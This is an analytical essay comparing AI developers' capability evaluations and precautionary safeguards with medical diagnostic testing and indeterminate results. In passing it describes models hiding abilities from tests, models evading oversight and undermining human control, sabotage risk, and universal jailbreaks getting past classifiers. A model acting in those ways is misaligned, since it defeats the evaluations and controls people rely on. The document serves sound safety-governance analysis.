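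Waiting works differently too, because a patient's troponin rises or falls on its own, while a finished model's weights stay the same. Over time, people change the tools and techniques they use with the model and learn more from using it. A developer can also compare successive models to see whether progress is speeding up, much as a doctor compares two troponin levels.

Such comparisons are hard to interpret without rules set in advance. *Section 2*, an outside summary of Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview, reports that the company combined many benchmarks into one score and compared the rate of improvement before and after a breakpoint. The later rate was between 1.86 and 4.3 times the earlier one, depending on where Anthropic put the breakpoint. The troponin pathway avoids this problem because the interval between tests and the size of change that matters are fixed before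 the patient arrives.

### A cheap screen, then a full assessment

Since full assessments are slow, several frameworks start with a quick screen. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) required a comprehensive assessment if automated tests showed at least a fourfold rise in effective compute since the last model to have one, or if six months of improvements in fine-tuning and elicitation had accumulated. Otherwise, the model needed no further testing.

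In the comprehensive assessment, Anthropic had to identify the main ways people could misuse the model and show through tests that it lacked the necessary skills. The testers had to try as hard as a realistic attacker would, using versions of the model without safety training, and forecast how much the results might improve before the next round. Under the policy, the assessment would ideally take about a month. If Anthropic could not show that the model lacked these skills, it had to act as though the model had passed the threshold.

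This screen measured how much a new model differed from the last one Anthropic had fully tested, so a mistake about the earlier model could carry over to a slightly better successor. The six-month limit put some bound on how long this could last.

METR's *AI Safety Framework for Pre-Frontier AI*, a template for developers behind the leaders, instead compares a model's benchmark scores with fixed limits. It lists eight public benchmarks as examples, four for general ability and four for abilities related to biology, cyberattacks and AI research. Developers set the limits themselves, and METR advises setting those for dangerous abilities well below the scores of human experts. A model that reaches any limit needs the full evaluation, as does a model with special training on biological data.

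Letting any one benchmark trigger the full evaluation makes the screen more sensitive but causes more false alarms. If harmless models each had a 10% chance of reaching each of the eight limits independently, 57% of them would need the full evaluation. The real figure would be lower because models that do well on one benchmark tend to do well on others. For the same reason, eight benchmarks catch fewer dangerous models than eight independent tests would.

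OpenAI's framework also has two stages of testing. OpenAI first runs "scalable evaluations", which are automated tests with preset scores that indicate a model may have reached a capability threshold. It can then run "deep dives", such as questioning by experts, laboratory studies and assessments by outside organizations.

In any such sequence, the initial screen needs to be especially sensitive, because a dangerous model it misses may never get the full assessment. Suppose the screen flags 90% of dangerous models and the full assessment detects 90% of those. The developer then catches 81% of dangerous models, and more than half of those it misses never reach the full assessment. The tuberculosis patients, by contrast, had both tests, and a positive result on either one could flag the disease.

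### Automated tests, experts and trials

A full assessment can combine automated tests, expert red-teaming and a controlled uplift trial. In expert red-teaming, specialists try to get dangerous help from a model and judge how useful that help is. An uplift trial compares people who have the model with people who don't. Anthropic used all three methods to assess Opus 4.6's biological abilities.

| | Automated tests | Expert red-teaming | Controlled uplift trial |
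|---|---|---|---|
| People needed | Few, once the tasks exist | More than a dozen specialists | 20 biologists with doctorates, plus expert graders |
| Time | Short enough to test many versions of a model | One week for a separate round with a US government center | Up to 20 hours of work over three days, plus recruitment and grading |
| What it measures | Whether the model can do set tasks | Whether specialists find its help valuable | How much better people do with the model |
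| Main weakness | Saturation and leaked answers | No comparison group, and experts may disagree | Small groups, and results that soon go out of date |

Opus 4.6 was the first Anthropic model to exceed the rule-out cut-offs on all six short computational biology tasks, so Anthropic could no longer clear it with those tests. The experts found it good at summarizing research and producing ideas quickly, but overconfident and poor at telling good ideas from bad ones. In the trial with 20 biologists, people with the model scored about twice as high as people without it, but graders did not broadly judge any single plan to be highly creative or likely to succeed. Anthropic concluded that the model was below its higher biological threshold. The more expensive methods were worth using here because they supplied evidence that the automated tests could not.

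Trials can also give misleading results, as another of Anthropic's biology trials shows. Specialists wrote a detailed laboratory protocol with a model's help, and graders counted critical failures out of a possible 18. Anthropic considered the ability ruled out if the average was above 1.8 failures.

| Model | Time allowed | Average critical failures |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4 | 2 days | 8.4 |
| Opus 4.6 | 3 days | 6.6 |
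| Opus 4.5 | 4 days | 5.6 |

All three results are far above 1.8, so the conclusion looks safe. But there are fewer failures when more time is allowed, so the trial can't show whether Opus 4.6 is more or less helpful than Opus 4.5. Anthropic acknowledged that the conditions may explain some of the differences.

The three methods also share weaknesses, so agreement among them is weaker evidence than it seems. They all depend on the developer's account of what an attacker would need, so none of them will test an easier route that the account leaves out. They mostly assess plans and computer work, not whether someone could carry out a plan in a laboratory. A model that hides its abilities could score low on all of them, although a trial participant's questions may look more like ordinary use than a benchmark does.

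Using the same family of models to take the tests and to check them can add another shared error. Anthropic had Claude look for problems in its automated tests of research ability, and Claude found grading failures and cases in which Opus 4.6 had broken a task's rules. Staff had found the same kind of rule-breaking by hand in Opus 4.5, which is some evidence that Claude's check can catch real problems. But the model taking the test and the model checking it could both miss a flaw that Claude tends to overlook.

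### The survey of 16 employees

Anthropic had no controlled trial to use for the AI research threshold, which was the ability to fully automate the work of an entry-level researcher at the company. Opus 4.6 had saturated most of the automated tests, and Anthropic wrote that it was in a "gray zone" where it could not easily rule the ability out or tell how close the model was. It based its conclusion that the model was below the threshold mainly on a survey of 16 technical staff.

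In the survey, Anthropic asked 16 people whether Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given better tools. Eleven said this was unlikely, three said it was likely, and two said it was already possible. Anthropic then contacted the other five. It reported that they had been thinking of a different or easier threshold, or had become more pessimistic on reflection, and that none of the 16 believed the model met the threshold.

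Anthropic used this result in its February 2026 Risk Report, which argued that Opus 4.6 posed very little risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research in any field. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) agreed with the conclusion but found the evidence inadequate.

METR's most serious criticism of the survey was that its lowest answer option, "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)", was too broad. Someone who thought there was a 40% chance and someone who thought there was almost none would have given the same answer, so even 16 such answers could not show that the chance was very low. METR recommended adding an option such as "less than 1%" or letting people write in any percentage.

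The wording may also have encouraged low answers. The survey's title mentioned the safety level at stake, and the table with the key question referred to abilities "that we don't expect to see in the next 3 months". METR also doubted that people can accurately judge how AI affects their own work, especially if they have spent little time with the model. Anthropic had reasonably included people who were not heavy users, because heavy users' work might be unusually easy to automate, but this probably meant that some respondents knew less about what the model could do.

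The follow-up seems to be a more serious problem than METR judged. METR called it minor because it saw no sign of strong pressure in the summaries Anthropic provided. However, Anthropic contacted only the people who gave a worrying answer. This is like retesting only the patients with positive results and accepting the second result, so the number of positives can fall but never rise. Anthropic had a reason to check, because several of the five had given other answers that didn't fit. But if all five had misunderstood the question or changed their minds, some of the other eleven might have done so too, and Anthropic did not report checking them.

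According to a summary of the original review by METR (2026), one of the five never directly answered the question in the follow-up, and Anthropic counted the missing response as a negative. The accurate result was 15 people who put the chance below 50% and one unknown. METR expected Anthropic to correct this.

A larger survey would reduce the effect of chance differences between respondents, but it would not make their errors independent. Colleagues who use the same tools, hear the same internal news and read the same leading question can all be wrong in the same direction. METR suggested that Anthropic also track algorithmic efficiency and research spending, which would help more with this problem because those measures don't depend on employees' impressions.

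METR also pointed out that progress could speed up greatly without full automation if AI did all the coding and ran all the experiments while people only chose the direction. No survey about replacing researchers could rule this out. METR thought Anthropic was probably right to assume that AI research would be automated before other dangerous fields, but wanted an explicit argument for it.

METR agreed with the conclusion because of evidence from outside Anthropic's report, mainly METR's own tests and the absence, after months of public use, of credible reports that Opus 4.6 had automated a dangerous field. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) describes its own software tasks as nearly saturated, a problem that had also weakened Anthropic's tests. Outside users' experience is more independent because it doesn't rely on either set of tasks or on Anthropic's staff, but it is available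 only after release.

Anthropic's next report placed more weight on how much AI speeds up the company's own work. According to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026), the August report said research was significantly faster with AI but not yet twice as fast. Anthropic still rated this risk "low", but with less confidence because its best task-based tests had saturated, according to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026).

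### When to stop testing

Testing should stop when no result from the remaining tests could change the decision. For a single medical test, the testing and test-treatment thresholds express this rule as probabilities. A developer can apply the rule more simply by writing down, before each test, what it would do after a high, middling or low result. If it would do the same thing in all three cases, the test can't affect the decision.

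The developer has to consider the remaining tests together. Suppose it thinks there is a 30% chance that a model has a dangerous ability, and it will do without stronger safeguards only if the chance is below 2%. If a low score on each test has a likelihood ratio of 0.2, one low score would leave a 7.9% chance, but low scores on two independent tests would leave 1.7%. A developer that considered only the next test would therefore stop too early. But if both tests used the same inadequate tools and so made the same errors, two low scores would not be enough. The developer should then apply the safeguards, or find a better test if one is worth the cost.

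The same reasoning applies to the survey. Under the 2025 policy, a model that could replace an entry-level researcher needed ASL-3 security and a written case that the company had controlled the risk of the model pursuing harmful goals. Anthropic was already releasing Opus 4.6 under ASL-3, and it had promised to write a report that met that standard for every model more capable than Opus 4.5, so a different survey result would have changed few immediate requirements. The result mattered much more for the public claim that the risk was very low, and the survey was too weak to support that claim.

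A test that can't change today's decision may still be worth running as research, for example to learn how scores relate to results in trials. But the decision should not wait for it. A trial that takes three months can't inform a release planned for next month unless the developer is willing to postpone it.

Developers also need a rule against testing until they get the answer they want. Suppose a dangerous model scores below the rule-out cut-off in 10% of runs. If its developer can run the test up to five times and accept the first low score, the model has a 41% chance of being cleared. The developer should decide the number of runs in advance and use all the results.

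A deadline limits the opposite problem, putting off a decision by always ordering one more test. Anthropic's 2025 policy gave the company about a month to clear a model, and otherwise treated the model as having crossed the threshold. METR's template is stricter in one respect, because a developer must halt further frontier development if it can't confirm within four weeks of starting the evaluation that its security is adequate for the model, and can't resume until it does.

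## Deciding which safeguards apply while the answer is unknown

A developer that can't tell whether a model has a dangerous ability still has to decide how to protect it in the meantime. It can stop training and evaluate the model again, apply the stronger safeguards as if the model had the ability, write a plan for that case, or argue in a public report that the risk is acceptable. Anthropic has used three of these approaches since 2023. In May 2025 it released Claude Opus 4 under stronger safeguards because it couldn't show that the model didn't need them, and it seems never to have determined whether it did. The precaution still looks right, because safeguards are worth having even against an unlikely danger if the burden they impose is small compared with the harm they prevent.

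### Four rules for an unclear result

Anthropic's 2023 policy was the strictest. If a model set off a warning and the safeguards for the next level were ready, the company had to turn them on before it continued training. If they weren't ready, it had to pause training and find out whether the test had been too cautious or the model really was close to the next level. The next step depended on what it found:

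- If the test had been too cautious and the model was nowhere near dangerous, Anthropic had to write new tests and update its policy before it resumed training.
- If the model was close to the threshold, training stayed paused until Anthropic had defined the next safety level and put its security measures in place.
- If the model had already passed the threshold, Anthropic had to lock down the weights at once, and senior staff had to decide whether to delete them.
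- If a released model turned out to be more capable than earlier tests had shown, Anthropic had to stop offering it to new customers and check existing uses for serious risks.

Under this rule, an unexplained warning was enough to stop training. A pause is expensive, and Anthropic promised to manage its finances so that it could afford one.

In October 2024 Anthropic stopped tying its response to preset tests and required itself to make a case that each model was far enough below the thresholds. Under version 2.2 of the policy, from May 2025, if Anthropic could not make that case, it would "act as though the model has surpassed the Capability Threshold". It had to apply the ASL-3 safeguards and run a further assessment to confirm that the model didn't need the next level up, ASL-4. Once it had done both, it could release the model and keep training new ones. In a footnote, Anthropic warned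 that there might be a "substantial period" in which models were not demonstrably close to a threshold but it could not rule out the risk.

The 2025 policy also covered the time before the safeguards were ready. Anthropic could use interim measures that gave the same assurance, such as blocking some answers, switching to a weaker model for dangerous subjects, or making its monitoring more sensitive. If no interim measure was good enough, it had to withdraw the model or, if the problem was security, delete the weights. It could not train an equally or more capable model until ASL-3 security was in place.

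Google's April 2026 framework leaves more to judgment. After an alert, Google writes a response plan. The plan usually centers on safeguards, but it may instead raise the alert threshold if the model still seems far from the critical level.

Google's Tracked Capability Levels cover smaller dangers than its critical levels. For example, in chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, the tracked level covers a material risk of attacks whose harm would be "significant but not severe", while the critical level covers help that adds to expected harm on a "severe" scale. At either level, a governance body must find the remaining risk acceptable before Google releases the model to outsiders. Only a model at a critical level also needs a safety case, a structured argument that it is safe enough to release.

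Google sets no general default for inconclusive assessments, but it defines one tracked level by what it cannot rule out. This level covers stealth and situational awareness, meaning a model's ability to get around basic oversight and to work out where it is running. A model reaches the level when these abilities mean that, without extra safeguards, Google "cannot rule out the model significantly undermining human control". Google must then reassess the risk periodically and, if it finds the risk from internal use unacceptable, add safeguards such as monitoring the model's written reasoning.

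Since February 2026, Anthropic has had no general default either. Under version 3.4, Anthropic publishes a Risk Report every three to six months, in which it must explain whether the benefits of its models justify the remaining risks. The chief executive and the staff member in charge of the policy make the final decision. The company still has a fixed plan to keep or improve its ASL-3 protections against one danger, that of models helping novices with known chemical and biological weapons. For more advanced dangers, it promises certain projects and a published argument, but it does not have to stop if it gets a particular result.

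Anthropic commits to delays in only two situations, both involving models that could automate or dramatically accelerate AI research. In the first, it has a clear lead over every competitor. In the second, all competitors with such models can make strong arguments for their safety, and Anthropic's own protections are weaker. If a close competitor is careless, Anthropic has not committed to wait, although it would "strongly consider" a pause. This situation seems at least as likely as the other two.

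In Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026), the case on misaligned models rests on eight numbered claims, such as that models are unlikely to have strong covert abilities. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (November 2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July had been low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. Under its 2025 policy, Anthropic would have had to apply the next safeguards if it had shared that kind of doubt about a capability threshold. Under the current policy, the disagreement has no automatic consequence.

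OpenAI combines pausing with acting as though a threshold has been passed. In July 2025 it treated ChatGPT agent, a model that could browse the web and carry out tasks, as having High capability in biology and chemistry, although it said it had no definitive evidence that the model could help a novice cause severe harm. Bengio and colleagues report that several other companies released models with extra safeguards that year because tests could not rule out that the models could meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons.

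OpenAI's precaution for GPT-6 Astra in August 2026 went further, because the company also paused some of its own work on the model. The precaution became a requirement the next month, when OpenAI classified Astra as Critical in cybersecurity.

| | What triggers a response | What happens meanwhile | What can end it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 2023 | A warning, with safeguards not ready | Training pauses | New tests and a revised policy, or finished safeguards |
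| Anthropic, 2024–2025 | No convincing case that the model is far enough below the threshold | Stronger safeguards apply, and release can go ahead | A convincing case |
| Google, 2026 | An alert threshold | Whatever the response plan contains | A judgment that the model is still far from the critical level |
| Anthropic, 2026 | No fixed trigger, but a report every 3–6 months | Whatever the company can justify in the report | A later report |
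| OpenAI, in practice | A level that OpenAI can't rule out | Safeguards for that level, with some work paused if it is Critical | A clearer result |

### The precaution for Claude Opus 4

Anthropic decided on the precaution after releasing Claude Sonnet 3.7, which had improved on some biology tasks related to weapons. The company wanted the ASL-3 protections to be working before it had to rely on them, and it expected to need time to improve them.

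The tests then strengthened the case for ASL-3. Opus 4 clearly did better than Sonnet 3.7 on some of the tasks Anthropic uses as stand-ins for weapons work, and some outside testers found it qualitatively different from any model they had tried. Anthropic could no longer rule out that the model needed ASL-3, though it did rule out a need for ASL-4. It also noted that models take longer to classify as they approach a threshold.

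A safety buffer is meant to give a developer time to prepare safeguards, and Anthropic's early start made it much easier to be cautious. If it had begun building the safeguards only after the unclear results, it would have had to postpone the release or rely on interim measures.

The safeguards against misuse were narrowly aimed at stopping users from getting help with long, multi-step weapons projects. Anthropic did not try to block every commonly available fact, such as the chemical formula of a nerve agent. The main concern was universal jailbreaks, which are ways of phrasing requests that reliably get past a model's protections.

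Separate AI models, called classifiers, checked what users asked and what Opus 4 wrote, and blocked dangerous material as it appeared. To train them, Anthropic listed forbidden uses, clearly permitted uses, and permitted uses close to the dangerous subject, then had a model generate examples of each. At first the classifiers covered only biological weapons. Slower monitoring systems looked for attacks the classifiers had missed, and Anthropic paid outsiders to report universal jailbreaks. Testers found a small number of potentially effective ones before the release. Anthropic aimed to strengthen the classifiers against new attacks within days or weeks.

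The security measures were meant to stop criminals and other non-state groups from stealing the weights. Anthropic used more than 100 controls, including a rule that two people must approve access to the weights. It also began to limit how fast data could leave the systems that hold them. Weights are large files, so a limit gives staff time to notice a theft. If a model's weights took up one terabyte and the limit was 10 megabytes a second, copying them would take about 28 hours.

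In the same month, version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy removed two groups from the threats that ASL-3 security had to withstand: employees working for a foreign state, and "sophisticated" insiders, meaning people with access to the systems that process the weights. Anthropic argued that its main fear was many people using an unguarded model, and that a universal jailbreak was more likely than theft to lead to this. That may be right, but the timing was bad, because when a company narrows a standard just before it first has to meet it, outsiders can't tell whether the old standard was excessive or the company just wasn't ready to meet it.

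Apparently no one has established whether Opus 4 needed these protections. In February 2026, even after the laboratory trial it had supported, Anthropic still described biology as a "zone of ambiguity" for its models in general. The company does not appear to have published a separate verdict on Opus 4, which stronger models had replaced by then. It now plans to keep ASL-3 protections for this danger indefinitely, although they began as a temporary measure.

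### How likely the danger has to be

Pauker and Kassirer's treatment threshold, H ÷ (H + B), is one way to test whether such a precaution is reasonable. For an AI model, H is the burden of safeguards that turn out to be unnecessary, and B is the harm they avert if the model is dangerous, minus that burden. If H is 1 and B is 99, the threshold is 1%, so the safeguards are worth having when the probability that the model is dangerous is above 1%.

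Under these assumptions, a 2% chance of danger justifies the safeguards, even though most people would call it unlikely. Anthropic could satisfy its 2025 policy by showing that a model was "unlikely" to reach a threshold without surprising advances, but that word could describe a 2% chance or a 20% chance. "Cannot rule out" is just as vague, and could require safeguards for a one-in-a-million chance, since nobody can completely rule that out. A developer that wants its rule to match its reasoning should state a probability.

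The threshold depends on how well the safeguards work and how much of a burden they impose. The table shows how likely the danger must be before a measure is worthwhile, assuming that a dangerous model without safeguards would cause 100 units of harm. Classifiers might impose a burden of 1 unit, and a long pause 20.

| Share of the harm prevented | Cost of 1 | Cost of 5 | Cost of 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
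| All | 1% | 5% | 20% |
| Half | 2% | 10% | 40% |
| A tenth | 10% | 50% | Never worthwhile |

A pause also has to be compared with the safeguards that could replace it. Suppose the possible harm is 100 units, safeguards impose a burden of 1 unit and prevent half the harm, and a pause imposes a burden of 20 units and prevents all of it. Safeguards are then worthwhile if the probability of harm is above 2%, but a pause is better than safeguards only above 38%, because it prevents 50 more units of harm for 19 more units of burden. If safeguards prevented 90% of the harm, a pause would never be worth the extra burden. If no safeguards were available, a pause would be worthwhile above 20%.

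This supports the order of steps in Anthropic's 2023 policy, under which the company paused only if it had no adequate safeguards ready. It also suggests that pausing after any unexplained warning makes sense only if the possible harm is very large. If the harm were 2,000 units instead of 100, a pause with a downside of 20 units that prevented all of the harm would be worthwhile at a probability of 1%.

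These figures are illustrative, and nobody can measure the harm of a catastrophe that has not happened. But inexpensive safeguards are worth having even if the numbers are inexact. If the harm were ten times smaller than assumed, fully effective safeguards would still be worthwhile at probabilities above 10%. A doctor reasons similarly when treating a patient in shock before confirming an infection.

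### The burden on legitimate users

Safeguards against misuse also hinder legitimate users. Dangerous requests are so rare that most of the requests even a good classifier blocks are harmless. Suppose 10 of every million requests about biology are malicious, and a classifier blocks 90% of those and 0.5% of the rest. It would block 9 malicious requests and about 5,000 legitimate ones, so more than 99% of the blocked requests would be harmless. Each legitimate request would still have only a 1 in 200 chance of being blocked.

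The burden falls mostly on people whose work resembles dangerous research, such as scientists who study viruses to make vaccines. Anthropic can exempt them from some of the blocking, but only if they belong to an organization it has vetted and already has a relationship with. This helps an established laboratory more than a student or a small company. Many others could use Claude Sonnet 4, a less capable model that Anthropic released at the same time without the ASL-3 protections.

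Security also takes staff. In its 2025 policy, Anthropic expected meeting the ASL-3 standard to require about 5–10% of its employees to work on security or related tasks. That is a large share, but much of the work would also protect the company's trade secrets. Anthropic later described the costs of ASL-3 as reasonable, though it has an interest in saying so and its assessment leaves out most of the burden on users.

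False alarms are therefore a reason to keep safeguards narrow and measure how often they block legitimate work, more than a reason to wait for certainty. They would be a stronger objection to a precaution that affected every user, such as withdrawing a model. The 2025 policy reflected this difference by requiring Anthropic to choose the adequate interim measure that changed its customers' experience least.

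Bengio and colleagues describe a related "evidence dilemma" for governments. Acting too early can entrench measures that don't work, while waiting for conclusive data can leave society exposed. A company can usually change a classifier faster than a legislature can change a law, so acting early is less risky for a company, provided it reviews the measure.

### The motive to find out

A developer that has already applied the stronger safeguards may also have less reason to pay for an expensive trial to find out whether they are needed, since the result may not change what it does. The Opus 4 case gives this objection some support, because Anthropic kept the safeguards and the question stayed open.

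Requiring safeguards only after somebody had proved that a model was dangerous would be worse, because the developer would save money by not investigating. When safeguards apply under uncertainty, the developer pays for protection it may not need, so it has a reason to find out. That reason is weak if the safeguards are cheap, but keeping cheap safeguards while the answer is unknown does little damage. The 2025 policy also limited the problem by still requiring the company to test whether the model needed the next level of protection.

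Sometimes it is sensible to stop arguing about a threshold. Anthropic judged Opus 4.6 to be below its AI research threshold but still published a report on the risk of sabotage by the model. That report was probably more useful than another survey of employees would have been.

But the answer also matters to people outside the company. Anthropic had hoped that crossing a threshold would help it persuade governments and other developers to act. It found instead that its uncertainty left it with "a weak external case" for action across the industry. Applying the safeguards protected users of Anthropic's models but did not show anyone else whether similar models were dangerous. Because so many people would benefit from knowing, governments have a good reason to pay for slow, expensive trials that a cautious developer no longer needs for its own decision.

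### When competitors go ahead

If a similar model is available without safeguards, an attacker can use that one instead. This moves a company toward the bottom row of the table of thresholds, where safeguards prevent only a tenth of the harm and are worthwhile only above 10%. When Google decides whether a release is acceptable, it considers its own model less likely to add to the risk if another company's public model is equally capable and has weaker protections.

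Anthropic rejected that argument in 2023. Its policy allowed it to lower a model's safety level if society's defenses improved or dangerous information became widely available, but other companies' language models did not count. Anthropic warned that counting them could lead to a "race to the bottom". It now takes competitors into account. In version 3.4 of the policy, it argues that a developer that pauses alone may let those with the weakest protections set the pace, and may lose its ability to do safety research.

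Each position is partly right, as an example with two companies shows. Suppose the companies have equally capable models. There is a 5% chance that the models are dangerous, and if they are, they will cause 100 units of harm without safeguards. Safeguards cost each company 1 unit. If the models are dangerous and only one company uses safeguards, they prevent 10 units of harm, because most attackers switch to the other model. If both companies use them, they prevent all 100.

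A company acting alone would pay 1 to prevent an average of 0.5 units of harm, which is a bad bargain. Two companies acting together would pay 2 to prevent an average of 5. But if one has already acted, the other can pay 1 to prevent a further 90 units, which is worth 4.5 on average. So restraint that looks pointless for the first company gives the second a good reason to follow, as long as the second cares about harm to society and not only its own profits.

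No company would have adopted a framework if each had waited for the others, and Anthropic's may have prompted others to follow. OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within months, and Anthropic reports that some companies later added classifiers for biological weapons comparable to its own. These companies may have had other reasons, such as expecting regulation.

The objection is stronger against pauses, which cost more and give competitors time to catch up. Even so, Anthropic chose to pause on its own. On November 30, 2026, Eadicicco (2026) reported in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* that the company had paused the general release of new advanced models so that its safety and security measures could keep up. Two days later, Anthropic still listed version 3.4 as its current policy, so the pause came without a new written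 rule. The pause shows that a company without a fixed default can still be cautious, but outsiders have to wait to see what it decides.

People who follow these policies disagree about whether Anthropic should have given up its fixed default. *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis from the research organization GovAI, argues that admitting constraints is better than keeping commitments that a company won't follow. GovAI also worries that other companies will use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a personal defense of the new version, points out that Anthropic could always revise its policy and had warned that it might do so if other developers did not make similar commitments. The 2023 version's exception for dangerous competitors, though, covered only an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state about to cause a global catastrophe, and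 required consultation with governments.

Some evidence suggests that Anthropic's detailed commitments were hard to keep. In a review of their first year, Anthropic found that it had finished one round of tests three days late, left basic elicitation techniques out of some tests, and not designed the tests in one area to establish the promised 6x buffer. These lapses are a good argument for simpler testing rules, but a much weaker one against a default for doubtful results, since Anthropic managed to apply such a default to Opus 4.

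One useful check in Version 3.4 is that Anthropic's board and the trust that helps oversee the company must both approve the Risk Report if an argument about competitors plays a major role in a decision to go ahead. Anthropic must also acknowledge when its models pose a significant risk in absolute terms, even if it thinks they add little to the total risk.

### What should end a precaution

The best reason to lift a precaution is strong evidence that the model lacks the ability. If safeguards are worthwhile when the probability that the model has the ability is above 1%, they should stay until that probability falls below 1%. A developer that starts at 20% would need evidence with a combined likelihood ratio of about 0.04, which is stronger evidence than a single low score usually provides.

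A change in the world could also justify lifting it. If better vaccines or faster detection made a biological attack less harmful, the benefit of the safeguards would fall and the threshold would rise. The 2023 policy allowed for this kind of change. Even without new evidence about the model, a developer could also replace a safeguard with one that works as well and blocks fewer legitimate requests.

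A year without a known attack is much weaker evidence, because the safeguards may be the reason for it. Logs of blocked requests can show how often people try to misuse a model, but not whether its answers would have enabled them to succeed. The release of a competing model without safeguards is also a poor reason on its own, because other companies' risk-taking doesn't show that the model is safe. In the two-company example, each company's risk-taking keeps the other from acting.

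Developers should lift deployment safeguards before security measures. A company that turns off a classifier and later learns this was a mistake can turn it back on the same day, although it can't undo any harm done in between. If someone steals the weights after the company relaxes its security, the company can't get them back, and the thief can keep finding ways to get more out of the model.

People who lift a precaution should have to explain why. Under Anthropic's 2023 policy, if the company decided a warning had been too cautious, it had to confirm that the model was not close to dangerous, write new tests, and get its board to approve a revised policy before resuming training. Google can raise an alert threshold as part of a response plan, which is faster but gives outsiders less to check.

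A fixed review date would help as well. The 2025 policy required Anthropic to re-approve its ASL-3 safeguards at least once a year to confirm that they were still good enough. Anthropic could also use this review to check whether the model still needs them and how much they have hindered legitimate users.

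## Reporting indeterminate results and checking that the lines hold

Researchers can make almost any test look better by leaving its indeterminate results out of the calculation. In a study of a blood test for celiac disease, sensitivity falls from 97% to 88% when patients in the indeterminate zone are included. AI developers can improve their apparent results in similar ways, by leaving out inconvenient tests or by moving a line after seeing the score. Most of their frameworks are too vague for outsiders to tell whether this has happened.

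### The celiac patients in the middle row

Celiac disease is an immune reaction to gluten that damages the small intestine. Doctors traditionally confirm it with a biopsy, but European guidelines let them skip the biopsy in some children whose blood contains at least ten times the normal limit of a certain antibody. In *Antibodies in the Diagnosis of Coeliac Disease*, Wolf, Hasenclever and colleagues (2014) checked this rule on children who had all had a biopsy. They counted a level below the normal limit as negative and a level at least ten times the limit as positive. Children with levels in between would need a biopsy.

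The 3×2 table below has a row for each test result and a column for each true condition. It covers the 1,044 children who were not known to lack the type of antibody the test measures. The middle row and the likelihood ratios can be calculated from the published counts.

| Antibody level | Celiac disease | No celiac disease | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten times the limit or more | 310 | 2 | about 305 |
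| In between | 32 | 17 | 3.7 |
| Below the limit | 10 | 673 | 0.03 |
| Total | 352 | 692 | |

The test found 310 of the 352 children with the disease, or 88%, which is the figure Wolf and colleagues report. Leaving out the middle row reduces the total to 320 and raises the figure to 97%. Of every 100 children with celiac disease, the blood test identifies 88 and misses 3, and the other 9 go on to a biopsy. A parent who hears "97%" would expect the test to identify 97.

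Of the 49 children in the middle row, 32 (65%) had celiac disease, compared with 34% of the whole group, so a result in the zone is a good reason to do the biopsy.

An indeterminate zone is an improvement when researchers report it openly. With a single cut-off at the normal limit, 19 healthy children would have tested positive instead of 2. In a clinic where 9% of children have the disease, a positive result from the single cut-off would be right 78% of the time, compared with 97% with two cut-offs. But with two cut-offs, about 3% of the children there would need a biopsy.

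Dropping inconclusive results can inflate different statistics in different studies. In the bladder cancer study described at the beginning, it would leave sensitivity almost unchanged but raise specificity from 83% to nearly 100% and the positive predictive value from 58% to 99%. Shinkins and colleagues consider publishing an extra figure alongside the usual ones, such as the share of all patients whom the scan classified correctly. In this study, the scan classified 84% of all patients correctly, compared with 99% of those with a clear result. But they warn that readers may look only at the familiar statistics, and that later reviews usually pool only sensitivity and specificity.

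### Intention to diagnose

In drug trials, researchers usually analyze every patient they assigned to a drug, including those who stopped taking it. The intention-to-diagnose approach applies the same principle to tests. A test with no clear result counts as a false negative if the patient has the disease and as a false positive if not.

Schütz (2013) applied this approach to CT scans of the heart's arteries in *Die Sechsfeldertafel in Kombination mit einer Intention-to-Diagnose Herangehensweise*, a thesis based on a 2012 paper with two colleagues. Of 120 eligible studies, 109 had scans that doctors could not evaluate, according to Landsheer, but only 26 of the 120 gave enough detail for a 3×2 table. Across those 26 studies, which had 2,298 patients, counting the scans that could not be evaluated lowered sensitivity from 98.2% to 92.7% and the likelihood ratio of a positive result from 9.1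 to 4.4.

Ma, Suri and Chu (2014) objected in *A trivariate meta-analysis of diagnostic studies accounting for prevalence and non-evaluable subjects* that this approach is too harsh. If, among people with the same true condition, a scan's chance of failing is unrelated to what it would have shown, the remaining scans are a fair sample, and dropping the failures does not distort sensitivity or specificity. In their simulations of a test with a true sensitivity of 70% and specificity of 90%, 10% of results were missing at random, and intention to diagnose gave estimates of about 61% and 79%. When they reanalyzed the 26 heart studies assuming that results were missing at random, sensitivity returned to 98%.

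Which side is right depends on why a result is missing. A score in the indeterminate zone is never missing at random, because the score itself put the patient there. The objection therefore doesn't justify dropping such results, as the Brazilian tuberculosis researchers did with their three samples. It is stronger for failed tests. In the bladder study, 5 of 747 scans failed for technical reasons unrelated to cancer, and the researchers reasonably reported them but left them out of the statistics. Heart scans are a harder case, because if the arteries that are hard to see are also the ones a scan would misjudge, dropping them makes the scan look more accurate than it is.

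Intention to diagnose can also overstate the likelihood ratio of a negative result. In the celiac table, it gives a ratio of 0.12, four times the true 0.03, because it counts as negative 32 children whose results were not. It fairly measures how often a test gives the people who take it a correct, definite answer, but a doctor with a clearly negative result should use the ratio from the bottom row of the celiac table. A full 3×2 table lets readers calculate both.

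Researchers often don't report indeterminate results adequately. Shinkins and colleagues collected 22 reviews covering 1,156 studies of diagnostic tests and found that only 35% of the studies did so. The share ranged from 0% to 66% between reviews, partly because reviewers interpreted the requirement differently. STARD, the standard reporting guideline for such studies, has a separate item on indeterminate results, which the EQUATOR Network's *Indeterminate results* explains.

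Besides the table, Shinkins and colleagues want researchers to plot the raw scores of people with and without the disease, and to explain how and when they chose the cut-offs. They also ask for a flowchart that accounts for every eligible patient. If researchers have to reduce three categories of result to two, they should count the middle results as positive or negative according to what doctors would do with those patients.

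### How large a zone is tolerable

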